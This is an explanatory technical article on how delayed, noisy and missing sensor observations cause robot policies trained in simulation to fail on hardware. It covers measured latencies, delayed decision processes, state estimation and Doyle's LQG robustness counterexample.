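# Delay, noise and missing observations in learned robot policies

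## What a robot policy sees in simulation and on hardware

A robot policy is a function that turns measurements of the world into commands for a robot's motors. It is usually a neural network, and engineers train it rather than write its rules by hand. Much of that training happens in physics simulators, because simulated robots cost little and can fall without damage. A simulator also stores the exact position, velocity and contacts of every object, so the policy can receive all of them without delay. A physical robot has only its sensors, whose readings arrive late, are somewhat inaccurate and sometimes don't arrive at all. Delay, noise and missing observations are a large part of what roboticists call the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulation a policy was trained in and the world it has to work in.

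A policy runs in a loop. At each control step, it receives an observation and computes an action. The motor controllers carry out the action, the world moves to a new state, and the sensors produce the next observation. The steps are short. For example, the four-legged robot with an arm in *UMI on Legs* (2024) ran its policy at close to 50 steps per second. The observation is whatever reaches the policy at a control step, as distinct from the true state, which is the exact current positions, velocities and contacts.

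Engineers train policies in two common ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one; the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions, and the network learns to produce the same actions from the same observations. A few dozen to a few hundred demonstrations can be enough for one task. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), which introduced a hand-held gripper for recording demonstrations, used 305 of them to teach a robot to set an espresso cup on its saucer. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions, learn mostly by imitation.

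### States, observations and the decision process

Reinforcement learning rests on a piece of mathematics called the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- a set S of possible states of the world;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward function R, which gives the expected reward for an action in a state.

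The name comes from the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. A policy in this setting is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) state in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that the effects of an action may be uncertain, but the agent (whatever is choosing the actions) always knows its current state.

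That is false for a robot, so the same paper also describes the partially observable version, the POMDP. It keeps the four parts and adds a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation given the last action and the state it led to. The policy now receives only the observation, not the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridor junctions look alike. A memoryless policy, which chooses its action from the current observation alone, has to do the same thing at every junction that looks the same, which they call "hardly a promising approach". To do better, the robot has to remember some of what it has seen and done.

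Work on robot arms uses the same formalism, sometimes loosely. *Catch Me If You Can* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models manipulation as a POMDP and gives the policy both an observation and a "robot state", which has the same symbol as the true state of the world. This looseness causes no problems in a simulator, but on hardware the robot's joint angles are also measurements and arrive late like the others.

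### One step in a simulator

Suppose a simulated arm has to catch a ball, and each control step lasts 20 milliseconds (ms). The physics engine pauses after each step. The program reads the ball's position and velocity and the arm's joint angles from memory and passes them to the policy network, which computes a command. The ball doesn't move during this computation, whether it takes 2 ms or 200 ms of real time. The engine then applies the command to the same state the program read, advances the physics by 20 ms and pauses again.

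*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) uses the term "turn-based interaction" for a setup in which the environment pauses while the agent chooses an action, and the agent pauses until the environment has moved. This suits a board game. For problems in which the environment keeps changing while the agent chooses, the paper describes pausing the simulator as one of several "tricks" that keep the standard mathematics applicable. Running the simulation as a single process makes this arrangement natural, because there are no messages between processes to wait for. The simulated environment in *Robotic Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues, 2023) runs this way, while the real one spreads cameras, motor control and policy over several processes that pass messages to each other.

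Pausing the simulator while the model runs is harmless if the missing time is added back. *Roboclock* (2026), a robotics benchmark, tracks simulated time and wall-clock time separately. It saves the state of the world when the policy receives its observation and suspends the physics while the model runs. Then it restores the saved state and runs the simulation forward, under the commands already in force, for as long as the model took plus a fixed control delay. The new action takes effect only after that. *RAVEL* (2026) paused the simulator during each run of the model so that it could vary the age of the camera image independently of the real computing time. Raising that age from two control steps to eight cut success on moving-object tasks from about 47% to 31%.

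Most simulated tests don't add delay, noise or missing observations, and in many of them adding delay would hardly matter. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLALagBench* that LIBERO and RoboCasa, two widely used test suites for robot arms, have static scenes. A slow model finishes later, but the objects are still where they were. A policy can therefore score well on such a suite even if it would miss anything that moves.

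### One camera frame on a real robot

On hardware, each stage of the sensor pipeline, which runs from a physical event to the policy's input, takes time. The camera's sensor first collects light, for 4 ms in the table tennis robot, and a longer exposure averages the scene over a longer stretch of the past. The camera then sends the raw image to the host computer. Software normally converts the sensor's mosaic of single-colour pixels into an ordinary colour picture, but D'Ambrosio and colleagues saved 1 ms per camera by training their ball detector on the raw mosaic. The host resizes and packages the image, often sends it over a network to a machine with a graphics processor, and waits for the model's output. That output stays in a buffer until the next command is due, then goes to the motor controllers, and the arm moves a little later.

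Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured the latency of the main stages on a robot with two small arms running π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. They had the arm sway in a sine wave in front of the camera, next to a screen showing the host computer's clock. The clock in each image records when the camera took it. One camera latency runs from that moment to the camera's own timestamp, and a second runs from the timestamp to the image's arrival at the host. The lags between the commanded motion, the motion in the video and the motion in the joint readings separate the arm's delay in moving from its delay in reporting that motion. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-VLA V2*, had already used much the same method on a different robot.

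| Stage | Path | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image taken, to the camera's timestamp | image only | 17.7 ± 1.8 ms | 55 ms |
| Camera's timestamp, to arrival at the host | image only | 32.8 ± 3.3 ms | 33 ms |
| Joint position, to its arrival at the host | robot state only | 26.4 ± 6.2 ms | 50 ms |
| Model inference | both | 61.6 ± 6.2 ms | – |
| Command sent, to motion of the arm | both | 15.3 ± 5.4 ms | 150 ms |

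The image and the joint reading travel in parallel, so the delays in a column should not all be added together. On the robot of Wu and colleagues, the image path takes 17.7 + 32.8 + 61.6 + 15.3 ms, or about 127 ms, from the moment the camera captures the scene to the moment the arm moves in response. That is nearly four camera frames at 30 frames per second, and an object moving at half a metre per second covers about 6 cm in that time. The state path takes 26.4 + 61.6 + 15.3 ms, or about 103 ms. Both totals are for the first action that could follow from the measurement. A VLA usually produces a sequence of future actions in one run, called an action chunk, and the measurement is even older by the time the later actions are carried out.

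The 127 ms is also a lower bound, because Wu and colleagues list preprocessing, network transmission and queueing in their timeline but give no measurements for them. *X-World* (2026) gives an idea of how much time such steps can add. Its model took 46 ms to run on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, but the deployed system refreshed its actions every 91 ms. Network transfer accounted for 32 ms of the 45 ms difference, and data processing and control overhead for the other 13 ms. These figures come from a different system and can't simply be added to the 127 ms, but they suggest that the steps around the model can take about as long as the model itself.

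These numbers don't carry over well from one robot to another. The arm of Yang and colleagues took ten times as long to follow a command, and they attribute most of that to the arm's own position controller, which trades speed for stability. Both teams used RealSense cameras, which are common in robotics laboratories, but the images arrived about 50 ms old in one case and 88 ms old in the other. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) puts the delay of RealSense cameras at over 100 ms and avoids them for that reason. Position tracking varies even more. In *UMI on Legs*, a motion-capture system reported the robot's pose 8 ms late and an iPhone reported it 140 ms late. Anyone who needs the latency of a particular robot more or less has to measure it. A single number also leaves out jitter, the variation from one step to the next. The ± 6.2 ms on the model's time, for example, comes from 620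 runs of the same model on the same machine.

### One formula for late, wrong and missing observations

For any one sensor channel, a joint angle say, a single formula covers all three problems:

o(t) = m(t) × [ s(t − d) + e(t) ]

The left side is the observation that the policy receives at time t. On the right, s is the true value, at time t − d, of the quantity that the sensor measures. For a camera, s is the picture a perfect camera would have taken at that time. The term e is the measurement error, and the mask m is 1 if the measurement arrived and 0 if it did not.

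An observation is delayed when d is greater than zero. Wu and colleagues measured a d of about 50 ms for the image and 26 ms for the joint angles, so the image and joint angles in one observation come from different moments. d covers only the delay before the observation reaches the policy. The total delay, up to the moment the action takes effect, also includes the time the model takes to compute the action and the time the arm takes to respond.

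The error e comes in three kinds. Noise has zero mean and changes at every step, bias stays constant through an episode, and drift grows or wanders slowly.

A mask of 0 stands for a dropped frame or a dead sensor. As written, the formula then gives the policy a zero, and some systems do this. Many others reuse the most recent value received, known as hold-last-value, which turns a missing observation into a delayed one. At 30 frames per second, each lost camera frame makes the held image another 33 ms older. Policies also receive old readings without any fault whenever sensors run at different rates. *RealDexUMI* (2026), a system for recording hand demonstrations, takes images at 30 per second and fingertip touch readings at 20, and pairs every image with the latest touch reading, which can be up to 50 ms old, not counting transmission time.

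The formula fits the POMDP with one adjustment. The standard observation function depends on the state that the last action led to, whereas a delayed observation depends on an earlier state. Kaelbling and colleagues note in a footnote that a model whose observations depend on the previous state can be converted to the standard form by enlarging the state space. For delayed observations, this means the state has to include enough of the recent past to contain whatever is still in the pipeline.

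### Training without sensor realism

When a policy is trained in a simulator without sensor realism, d and e are 0 and m is 1 at every training step. The observation is the true state, or an exact function of it such as a rendered image, and training never rewards the network for handling anything else.

Simulator training can be elaborate in other respects and still fit this description. Domain randomization means drawing the simulator's settings at random during training, so that the policy learns to work across a range of settings, in the hope that the real robot falls within that range. The aim is often zero-shot transfer, which means running the policy on the hardware with no further training. D'Ambrosio and colleagues transfer policies this way, and by default they randomize how strongly the ball bounces off the table and the paddle. Randomizing the bounce alone would still give the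 policy the ball's exact position. They also add random noise to that position and simulate the latencies they measured on the robot.

A policy trained on recorded data sees real sensor noise and any lost frames that nobody filtered out, but not necessarily realistic timing. Yang and colleagues note that VLA training presents an ideal world in which observation is instant and actions take effect at once. The usual recipe pairs each image with the joint reading logged at the image's timestamp, but the timing of both can be wrong.

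The numbers from Wu and colleagues illustrate this. Suppose a team recorded demonstrations on that robot using the usual recipe. The image shows the scene 17.7 ms before the timestamp and the joint reading describes the arm 26.4 ms before it, so the joint reading is about 9 ms older than the image. When the team deploys the policy and feeds it the newest image and joint reading, the image is 50.5 ms old on arrival and the joint reading is still 26.4 ms old, so the image is now about 24 ms older. Although the sensors are the same, the policy receives a combination of hand position and image that never occurred in its training data. The relative timing has shifted by about 33 ms, which corresponds to about 16 mm of motion if the arm is moving at half a metre per second.

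Engineers can correct this timing mismatch in the data, on the robot, or both. *DexUMI* (2025) corrects the data by subtracting each sensor's measured latency from the time of receipt to recover the time of capture, then interpolating the other streams to match the camera. *Universal Manipulation Interface* needs almost no correction in its recordings, because images, motion and gripper width all come from one synchronized video camera. Its policies therefore learn from aligned streams, and the system handles delays at deployment. It lines up every stream with the slowest one, sends commands early to allow for the arm's lag, and discards actions whose time has already passed. According to the paper, leaving the mismatch uncorrected can badly hurt performance on fast tasks that need precise hand-eye coordination, such as tossing objects into bins.

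Adjusting timestamps cannot undo a delay's effect on what the demonstrator did. A person who steers a robot through a lagging video feed notices an overshoot late, stops, waits for the picture to catch up and then corrects. The recording includes the overshoot, the pause and the correction. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports that π0.5 policies trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90% of the extra path length. When 80% of the data had detours, the robot took 29% longer. The experiment did not isolate detours caused by video lag, so it does not show how much of a policy's hesitation comes from that lag, but it makes it likely that some of it does.

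## Why a policy trained on the true state can fail on hardware

A short argument concludes that a policy trained on the true state can fail on a real robot even if the simulator's physics is perfect:

1. When the policy receives the true state, some memoryless policy is optimal, so training rewards neither memory nor caution about the measurements.
2. Hardware supplies an observation that is old, somewhat wrong and sometimes incomplete.
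3. The policy treats that observation as the current state, so its action is wrong by roughly the policy's sensitivity times the observation error.
4. The wrong action changes the next state, so errors can build up.

Suppose an object moves at 0.5 m/s and the policy receives its position 100 ms late. The object is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m, or 5 cm, ahead of the position the policy received. The policy computes the right action for that old position, so a gripper with 2 cm of clearance on each side will miss.

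Real observations are late and imperfect, and their timing can also be irregular. In *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays*, Sandha, Garcia and colleagues (2020) measured the gaps between camera images on a small self-driving car. The camera was set to 30 images per second, but the gaps ranged from 20 to 45 ms.

### Why training on the true state doesn't reward memory

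In every finite MDP, some fixed rule assigning one action to each state earns as much expected reward as any other policy. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) starts from this result and shows how badly it can fail when a policy can't tell two states apart.

One example has two states, which produce the same observation, and two actions. In each state, one action earns a reward of R and moves the world to the other state, while the other action earns −R and leaves the state unchanged. The action that earns R in one state earns −R in the other. Later rewards count for less, because each step of waiting multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ.

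With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, a policy that observes the state receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A memoryless policy that always picks the same action gets at best one reward of 1 and then −1 forever, for a total of −8. A memoryless policy that chooses by coin toss at each step averages 0. A policy that alternates between the two actions gets at least 8 and needs to store only its last action. The gaps between these totals grow without limit as R increases.

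This is a worst case, since the two states look identical but call for opposite actions. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems, although finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. When a robot arm misjudges a cup's position by a millimetre, the action it needs is usually nearly the same. So the theorem's guarantee no longer holds on hardware, but how much performance drops depends on the task. A policy trained on the true state may also not be the best memoryless policy for the robot's observations, because it wasn't trained on them.

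The theorem implies that a policy can do without memory when the state is known, not that memory does harm. Experiments are roughly consistent with this. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) compared trained networks with and without memory on four simulated walking and running robots. With the full state available, the memoryless network often got the highest reward, and memory did not reliably help, though a transformer did best on one robot.

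Training on the true state also doesn't teach a policy to allow for sensor error. If the policy receives the exact position of a table's edge, it can move a cup past it with a millimetre to spare, and the reward doesn't favour leaving more room. Randomizing the simulated physics may teach it to leave some margin for variation in friction or weight, but not for errors in its sensors.

### From a wrong observation to a wrong action

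Write π(s) for the action that the policy chooses in state s. If the observation is off by a small error e, then

π(s + e) − π(s) ≈ K × e

where K is the policy's sensitivity, meaning how much the action changes per unit of change in the input. Suppose a policy moves the hand towards an object at 4 m/s for every metre of distance. A 5 cm error in the object's position then makes the commanded speed wrong by 0.2 m/s.

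Vogt-Lowell and colleagues prove a related bound for sensors that fail at random and read zero while they are down:

average lost reward ≤ [ L_Q × L_π / (1 − γ) ] × Σ (1 − u_i) × h_i

L_π is the sensitivity of the policy's action to its input, and L_Q is the sensitivity of future reward to the action. For each sensor i, u_i is the fraction of time it works and h_i is the average size of its reading, which is also the average error when a zero replaces the reading. The loss is therefore at most a product of the policy's sensitivity, the reward's sensitivity and the input error. This bound may be very loose for a particular robot.

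Both formulas assume that the action changes smoothly with the observation. Many robot policies also make discrete decisions, such as when to close a gripper. Near the switching point, a millimetre of error can change the decision, while far from it an error of several centimetres may have no effect. Training on exact inputs does little to discourage actions that change sharply with the observation, unless the reward penalizes jerky motion.

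### When errors build up

A wrong action need not lead to a worse one, because feedback also corrects mistakes. Let δ be the distance between the state the robot reaches and the state it would have reached with perfect observations. For small errors in one dimension,

δ(t + 1) = c × δ(t) + b × K × e(t)

Here b is how far one unit of action moves the state in one step, and c is the fraction of an error that remains after the policy has had one step to correct it.

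Suppose each step multiplies the robot's distance from the path it would follow with the true state by c, and sensor error adds another 1 mm. If c is 0.9, the distance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 mm. If c is 1.1, it passes a metre within 50 steps, which is about one second on many robots. A policy that is stable with the true state has c below 1, at least near the states it usually visits, so a steady sensor error often causes a limited offset rather than a collapse.

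Errors can grow without limit in at least two ways. First, observation errors can lead the robot into states that were rare in training, where its corrections may be poor. Second, the observation error can depend on the robot's own motion. A delayed reading is off by however much the state has changed since it was taken, so each correction changes the next error, which can make a stable control loop unstable. Fast, unstable robots can tolerate little delay. Sandha and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues on a two-legged robot that quickly fell with a sensing delay of 10 ms.

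### The objection from state estimation

Control engineers reasonably object that the policy can be given an estimate of the state instead of the raw observation. A state estimator computes the likely current state from past measurements, past commands and a model of the robot. If the estimate is good, a policy designed for the true state can use it, so training on the true state was not a mistake.

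In one important case, this two-part design is the best possible. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, describe the separation principle, according to which engineers can in certain cases solve the control problem and the estimation problem separately. The standard case has the name linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, after its three conditions:

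- The system is linear: x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), with measurements y(t) = C x(t) + v(t). Here x is the state, u is the command, and A, B and C are known matrices.
- The cost is quadratic: the controller minimizes the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R set the price of state errors and of effort.
- The disturbance w and the sensor noise v are Gaussian, with zero mean, and independent from one step to the next.

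The optimal command is then u(t) = −K x̂(t), where x̂ is the estimated state. The matrix K is the same one an engineer would choose if the true state were available. The estimate comes from a Kalman filter:

x̂(t + 1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L [ y(t) − C x̂(t) ]

The filter predicts the next state from the model, then corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected measurements. The matrix L sets how strongly it corrects. Computing L doesn't require the costs Q and R, and computing K doesn't require the noise levels.

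Some of the conditions can be relaxed. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves that the principle still holds when the initial state is not Gaussian, and attributes this to the linear system and quadratic cost. Georgiou and Lindquist extend the principle to other kinds of noise and to systems with delays, so a delay alone does not invalidate it.

Robots break the other two conditions more seriously, because contact is not linear and success at grasping a cup is not a quadratic function of the state and commands. Georgiou and Lindquist also point out that early proofs often assumed, without checking, that the choice of commands doesn't affect how accurate the estimate is. This holds in the LQG case, but an arm that blocks its own camera makes its estimate worse. Acting on the best estimate can also be a mistake. If a cup is equally likely to be on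 the left or the right of a post, the best estimate is its average position, which is at the post. The robot should look again before it reaches, but a policy trained on the true state had no reason to learn to do that.

The objection is still strong when a robot is nearly linear and its model is accurate, because a good estimator reduces the observation error and, with it, the action error. But the filter's equation contains the model's matrices A, B and C, so errors in the model lead to errors in the estimate.

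### Doyle's counterexample

A controller that reads the true state and minimizes a quadratic cost is guaranteed to tolerate some error in the model. In continuous time, for example, the system stays stable even if the motor has half its modelled effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that there is no such guarantee when the controller uses a Kalman filter's estimate of the state instead.

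His proof is a system with two state variables, one motor and one noisy sensor that measures only the first variable. Let m be the motor's actual strength divided by its modelled strength, so that m = 1 means a perfect model. The design has two adjustable numbers: q is the cost of state errors and σ is the assumed strength of the disturbances. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), stability requires

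1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

For q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, and the system is stable only if m lies between 0.92 and 1.01. A motor just over 1% stronger than the model therefore makes it unstable. As q and σ grow, the margin on either side of m = 1 shrinks towards zero. Not every LQG design is fragile, but Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each one.

Reinforcement learning can find the same fragile solutions. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) ran a simple policy search on a version of Doyle's system with steps of 0.1 seconds. The search started from 30,000 random policies and improved each one with 100 gradient steps. The best policy's cost was about 8% above the optimum, but a motor about 1.1% stronger than in training would have made the system unstable.

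That policy had memory and was trained with sensor noise. Both are common remedies for the problems in this section, but neither gave it a useful margin. Stronger random disturbances don't help either, because the optimal controller's margins on this system shrink as the disturbances grow. Randomly changing the motor's strength during training, by up to 40% in either direction, did widen the margins, but it worsened performance when the model was right.

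Learning to control a fragile system can also take a lot of data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on how far any controller learned from a fixed set of recorded runs falls short of optimal performance. The limit holds even if the policy receives a history of observations. In an example modelled on Doyle's, a number σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. This gap grows as σ to the power −3/2 as σ shrinks, so a σ one hundred times smaller requires roughly a thousand times as many runs for the same result. The proof concerns linear systems with unknown parameters, so little of it applies directly to a neural network trained in a simulator with unlimited data.

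### Slow tasks

At 2 cm/s, a delay of 100 ms shifts an object's observed position by 2 mm, which most grippers can tolerate. Many robot tasks are this slow, and the static test scenes that Wen and colleagues criticize are slower still. For such tasks the argument is valid, but delay hardly matters. Moving slowly does not correct for a camera mounted 5 mm out of place or reveal an object hidden behind the robot's hand.

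A robot can also slow down on purpose, but only if its training gave it a reason to. Sandha and colleagues trained two kinds of policy for their car, both with delays that varied randomly between training episodes. One received only camera images, and the other also received the current computing latency and the time between images. On a real track 52 cm wide, they fixed the latency at three values and counted completed laps out of 24 attempts. The speeds come from the simulated track.

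| Latency | 20 ms | 60 ms | 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps, images only | 20 | 11 | 7 |
| Laps, images and timing | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Speed, images only | 1.45 m/s | 1.44 m/s | 1.45 m/s |
| Speed, images and timing | 1.50 m/s | 1.45 m/s | 1.40 m/s |

The policy that received the timing drove about 7% slower at the longest latency, mostly by slowing down in the curves, and completed nearly twice as many laps as the policy that didn't. It still failed 11 times out of 24. At 1.4 m/s, the car travels 14 cm in 100 ms, which is more than half the distance from the centre line to the edge of the track. In other tasks, such as responding to an incoming ball or recovering from the start of a fall, the robot can't choose to go slower.

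### Telling sensor causes from physics causes

When a policy works in simulation and fails on a robot, the sensors are only one possible cause. The simulator may also have the wrong friction, the wrong masses or motors that respond too well. Comparing success in simulation with success on hardware can't show which of these caused the failure, because both the sensors and the physics changed.

Training a policy without sensor effects and then testing it on the robot gives better evidence, but the results are still ambiguous. Sandha and colleagues cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which success on the real robot fell from 89% to 29% when training no longer varied the timing. Varying the timing may also have made the policy more tolerant of wrong physics, so delay alone may not explain the drop. Some table tennis policies of D'Ambrosio and colleagues transferred without simulated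 latency, so simulating delay is not always necessary.

A cleaner experiment keeps the robot and the policy fixed and changes only the observations or their timing. The lap counts above come from such an experiment, in which the team varied computing time. Longer computing time makes the action late, just as an old image would. The car, the track and the trained networks were the same at every latency, so wrong friction in the simulator can't by itself explain the fall from 20 laps to 7. The four failures at 20 ms could still have come from the physics, the images or the remaining delay. To investigate failures like these, an engineer could improve the observations instead. If a policy takes positions as input, for example, the engineer could supply them from an accurate motion-capture system. If the failures stop, the sensors were at least part of the cause.

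The most informative version varies both factors, in a simulator where the engineer controls them. The same policy runs with true and with realistic observations, each under the original physics and under physics fitted to the real robot. Doyle's system with q = σ = 60 shows why all four combinations are necessary:

| | Motor as modelled | Motor 5% stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Controller reads the true state | stable | stable |
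| Controller reads the filter's estimate | stable | unstable |

The failure occurs only when the 5% error in the motor model combines with an unmeasured second variable, so testing the sensors or the motor alone would not reveal it. Either a more accurate motor model or a sensor for the second variable could fix it.

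## Delay and acting on a past state

A late observation can still accurately describe a past state. If the policy also has the commands the robot has carried out since then, it may be able to work out the current state. How well this works depends on where the delay arises, how much it varies and how fast small errors grow during the delay.

### Where the delay arises

With an observation delay of d control steps, the policy at step t receives the state from step t − d. With an action delay of d steps, it receives the current state, but the action it chooses at step t takes effect at step t + d. Computing delay is the time between an observation arriving and the action being ready. Wu and colleagues' robot had all three delays. Its computing delay was the longest, at about 62 ms.

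*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral thesis, points out that when computing an action takes longer than one control step, a new observation arrives before the policy has finished computing the previous action. If the policy uses its own past actions as input, the latest one is not yet available. The thesis assumes that computing takes less than one step, and suggests using longer steps where it doesn't. A robot that runs at 50 steps per second has 20 ms steps, so a model that takes 62 ms to compute an action would need steps more than three times as long.

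### How delay varies over time

The simplest model is a constant delay. According to the thesis, this is realistic enough when the delay's variation is small compared with a control step. The constant delays it cites range from one step in simulated driving to 63 steps in controlling fluid flow.

A delay can also be steady but unknown in advance. In *DiAReL*, Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues (2023) trained policies to control two joints of a KUKA robot arm at 50 steps per second. Their simulator drew a delay of up to 0.3 seconds at the start of each episode and kept it fixed until the end. Because the delay is constant within an episode, a policy with memory can in principle estimate it from how long its commands take to show up in the observations.

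A wireless link can add a lot of jitter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) measured WiFi delays between a flying robot and the computer controlling it, and a few messages took as long as a second. The delay may also depend on what the robot does, because a robot that flies further from the computer may get a worse connection. The thesis reports finding no reinforcement learning work on delays of that sort.

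Real delays are rarely a whole number of steps. Ramstedt and colleagues round them up, which would turn Wu and colleagues' total delay of 127 ms into seven steps of 20 ms. A more exact model splits the step in which the new action arrives, applying the old action until then and the new one for the rest of the step.

### Sensors with different delays

Much of the theory assumes one delay for the whole observation, but a robot's sensors usually have different delays. If joint angles arrive one step late and images three steps late, then at step 10 the policy receives joint angles from step 9 and an image from step 7. Ramstedt and colleagues advise keeping enough past actions to cover the oldest part of the observation, which in this example means the last three actions.

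The actions alone may not be enough, though. To predict forward from step 7, the policy needs the whole state at step 7, including the joint angles. Those arrived at step 8, so the policy has to store older joint readings as well as actions.

An engineer can instead hold back the joint readings until the matching image arrives, as *Universal Manipulation Interface* does to line up its streams. Every sensor then has the same delay, so the simpler theory applies, but the policy loses the two most recent steps of information about the robot's own arm.

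### The delayed decision process

Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007), in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*, define a delayed MDP by adding one number to the ordinary MDP, the constant delay d. The delayed observation s(t − d) does not have the Markov property on its own. To restore it, the policy also keeps the d actions it has chosen since then. The result is the augmented state:

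x(t) = [ s(t − d), a(t − d), a(t − d + 1), …, a(t − 1) ]

The next observation will be s(t − d + 1). In the original MDP, its probabilities depend only on s(t − d) and a(t − d), which are the first two entries of x(t). To form x(t + 1), the remaining actions move up one place and a(t) goes on the end. So x(t) and a(t) determine the probabilities of x(t + 1), and no older state or action would improve the prediction.

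The augmented state also contains everything the policy can know about the present. For d = 2,

P( s(t) | x(t) ) = Σ T( s′ | s(t − 2), a(t − 2) ) × T( s(t) | s′, a(t − 1) )

where the sum runs over every state s′ that the world might have passed through at step t − 1. Longer delays add one factor of T per step.

A policy that acts on old observations without accounting for its recent actions can repeatedly overshoot its target. For example, a hand moves along a rail by 1 cm per step, its target is 3 cm away and its observed position is three steps old. A memoryless policy moves the hand towards the target whenever the observed position is off it. After three steps the hand is on the target, but the policy still receives the starting position, so the hand keeps going. It stops at 6 cm, when the observed position is 3 cm. The next observations show the overshoot, so the hand turns back, overshoots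 again and keeps swinging between 0 and 6 cm forever. If the policy adds its last three moves to the old position, it gets the current position and stops the hand at 3 cm.

With a delay of d steps, augmenting the state turns an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions into one with |S| × |A|^d states. With 5 actions and a delay of 4 steps, the number of states grows by a factor of 5⁴ = 625, so 1,000 states become 625,000. With a delay of 10 steps, the factor is nearly 10 million. Walsh and colleagues prove that in the worst case no smaller MDP is sufficient, and that planning with a constant delay is NP-hard in general. In their experiments, planning over the augmented states became infeasible beyond a delay of 5 steps.

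A neural network doesn't need a table with an entry for every state. For an arm with seven joints and a delay of seven steps, the past actions add only 49 numbers to the input. Training is still harder, because the network has to learn how those actions have changed the arm's state since the delayed observation.

*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) proves that under action delay, a policy based on the current state alone, without the action history, can be enough if the policy may change from step to step. This is of limited use for a robot that runs one fixed network.

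### When observation delay and action delay are equivalent

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, showed how to turn an MDP with constant or random delays into an ordinary MDP that differs only in the size of its state space. It follows that an observation delay and an action delay of the same length are equivalent.

To see why, take d = 3 and consider the action that takes effect at step 10. Under observation delay, the policy chooses it at step 10, when it has the state from step 7 and remembers its actions up to step 9. Under action delay, the policy chooses it at step 7, when it has the state from step 7 and has already chosen the actions that will take effect at steps 7, 8 and 9. The policy has the same information in both cases, so the best action is also the same.

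The original result requires that the task go on indefinitely and that each reward arrive no earlier than the observation of the state that produced it. An earlier reward would give the policy information about the present. For example, the policy could detect contact with the table from a penalty three steps before the contact appears in the camera image. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) still makes this assumption about reward timing, for the same reason. A deployed policy usually doesn't receive its reward as an input, so early rewards matter less on a working robot. In a simulator, the engineer can choose when the training algorithm gets the reward, and Malmir and colleagues got better results with immediate rewards.

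Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a stronger version. It covers tasks of any length, partial observations and teams of cooperating agents. Every policy for one kind of delay has a counterpart for the other that produces the same sequences of states, observations and actions with the same probabilities. For a single robot, the main conditions are these:

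- queued actions take effect in the order in which the policy chose them;
- the first d actions are based on the same information in both cases.

The paper describes the start-up condition as its strongest assumption. Under action delay, the queue must be filled with commands before the policy's first action takes effect, and the equivalence holds only if the policy itself chose those commands from the same starting information.

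Sintes and colleagues also prove that observation and action delays add up, so an observation delay of three steps and an action delay of one step are equivalent to an observation delay of four. An engineer simulating a robot can therefore apply the whole delay to either the observations or the actions. This works only for the delay that all sensors share, because delaying the action cannot reproduce an image that is older than the joint reading paired with it.

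Although observation delay and action delay are equivalent problems, they may not be equally easy to learn. Many reinforcement learning algorithms update their estimate of an action's value from the reward that arrives right after it. Under action delay, that reward results from the action chosen d steps earlier, so the algorithm credits the wrong action. Sintes and colleagues correct this by storing each decision for d steps and updating its value only when the action takes effect. Another option is to train under observation delay and deploy under action delay, which worked without further training in Multiwalker, a simulated task for several walking robots.

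### Random delays and messages out of order

When the delay varies, a list of past actions doesn't tell the policy which of them have already affected the observation. Ramstedt and colleagues therefore add the delays themselves to the augmented state:

x(t) = [ latest observation, last K actions, observation delay, action delay ]

K is the longest total delay the designer allows for. The action delay includes computing time. If both delays are constant, they carry no information, so the definition reduces to the earlier one.

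Messages can also arrive out of order. Suppose an image taken at step 10 arrives at step 14, and one taken at step 11 arrives at step 13. At step 13 the policy uses the image from step 11, which is two steps old. When the older image arrives at step 14, the receiving program compares the timestamps and discards it, so the policy keeps using the image from step 11, now three steps old. The age of the observation in use can therefore fall by several steps at once but rise by only one step at a time. The robot applies the same rule to actions, keeping the one the policy began computing most recently.

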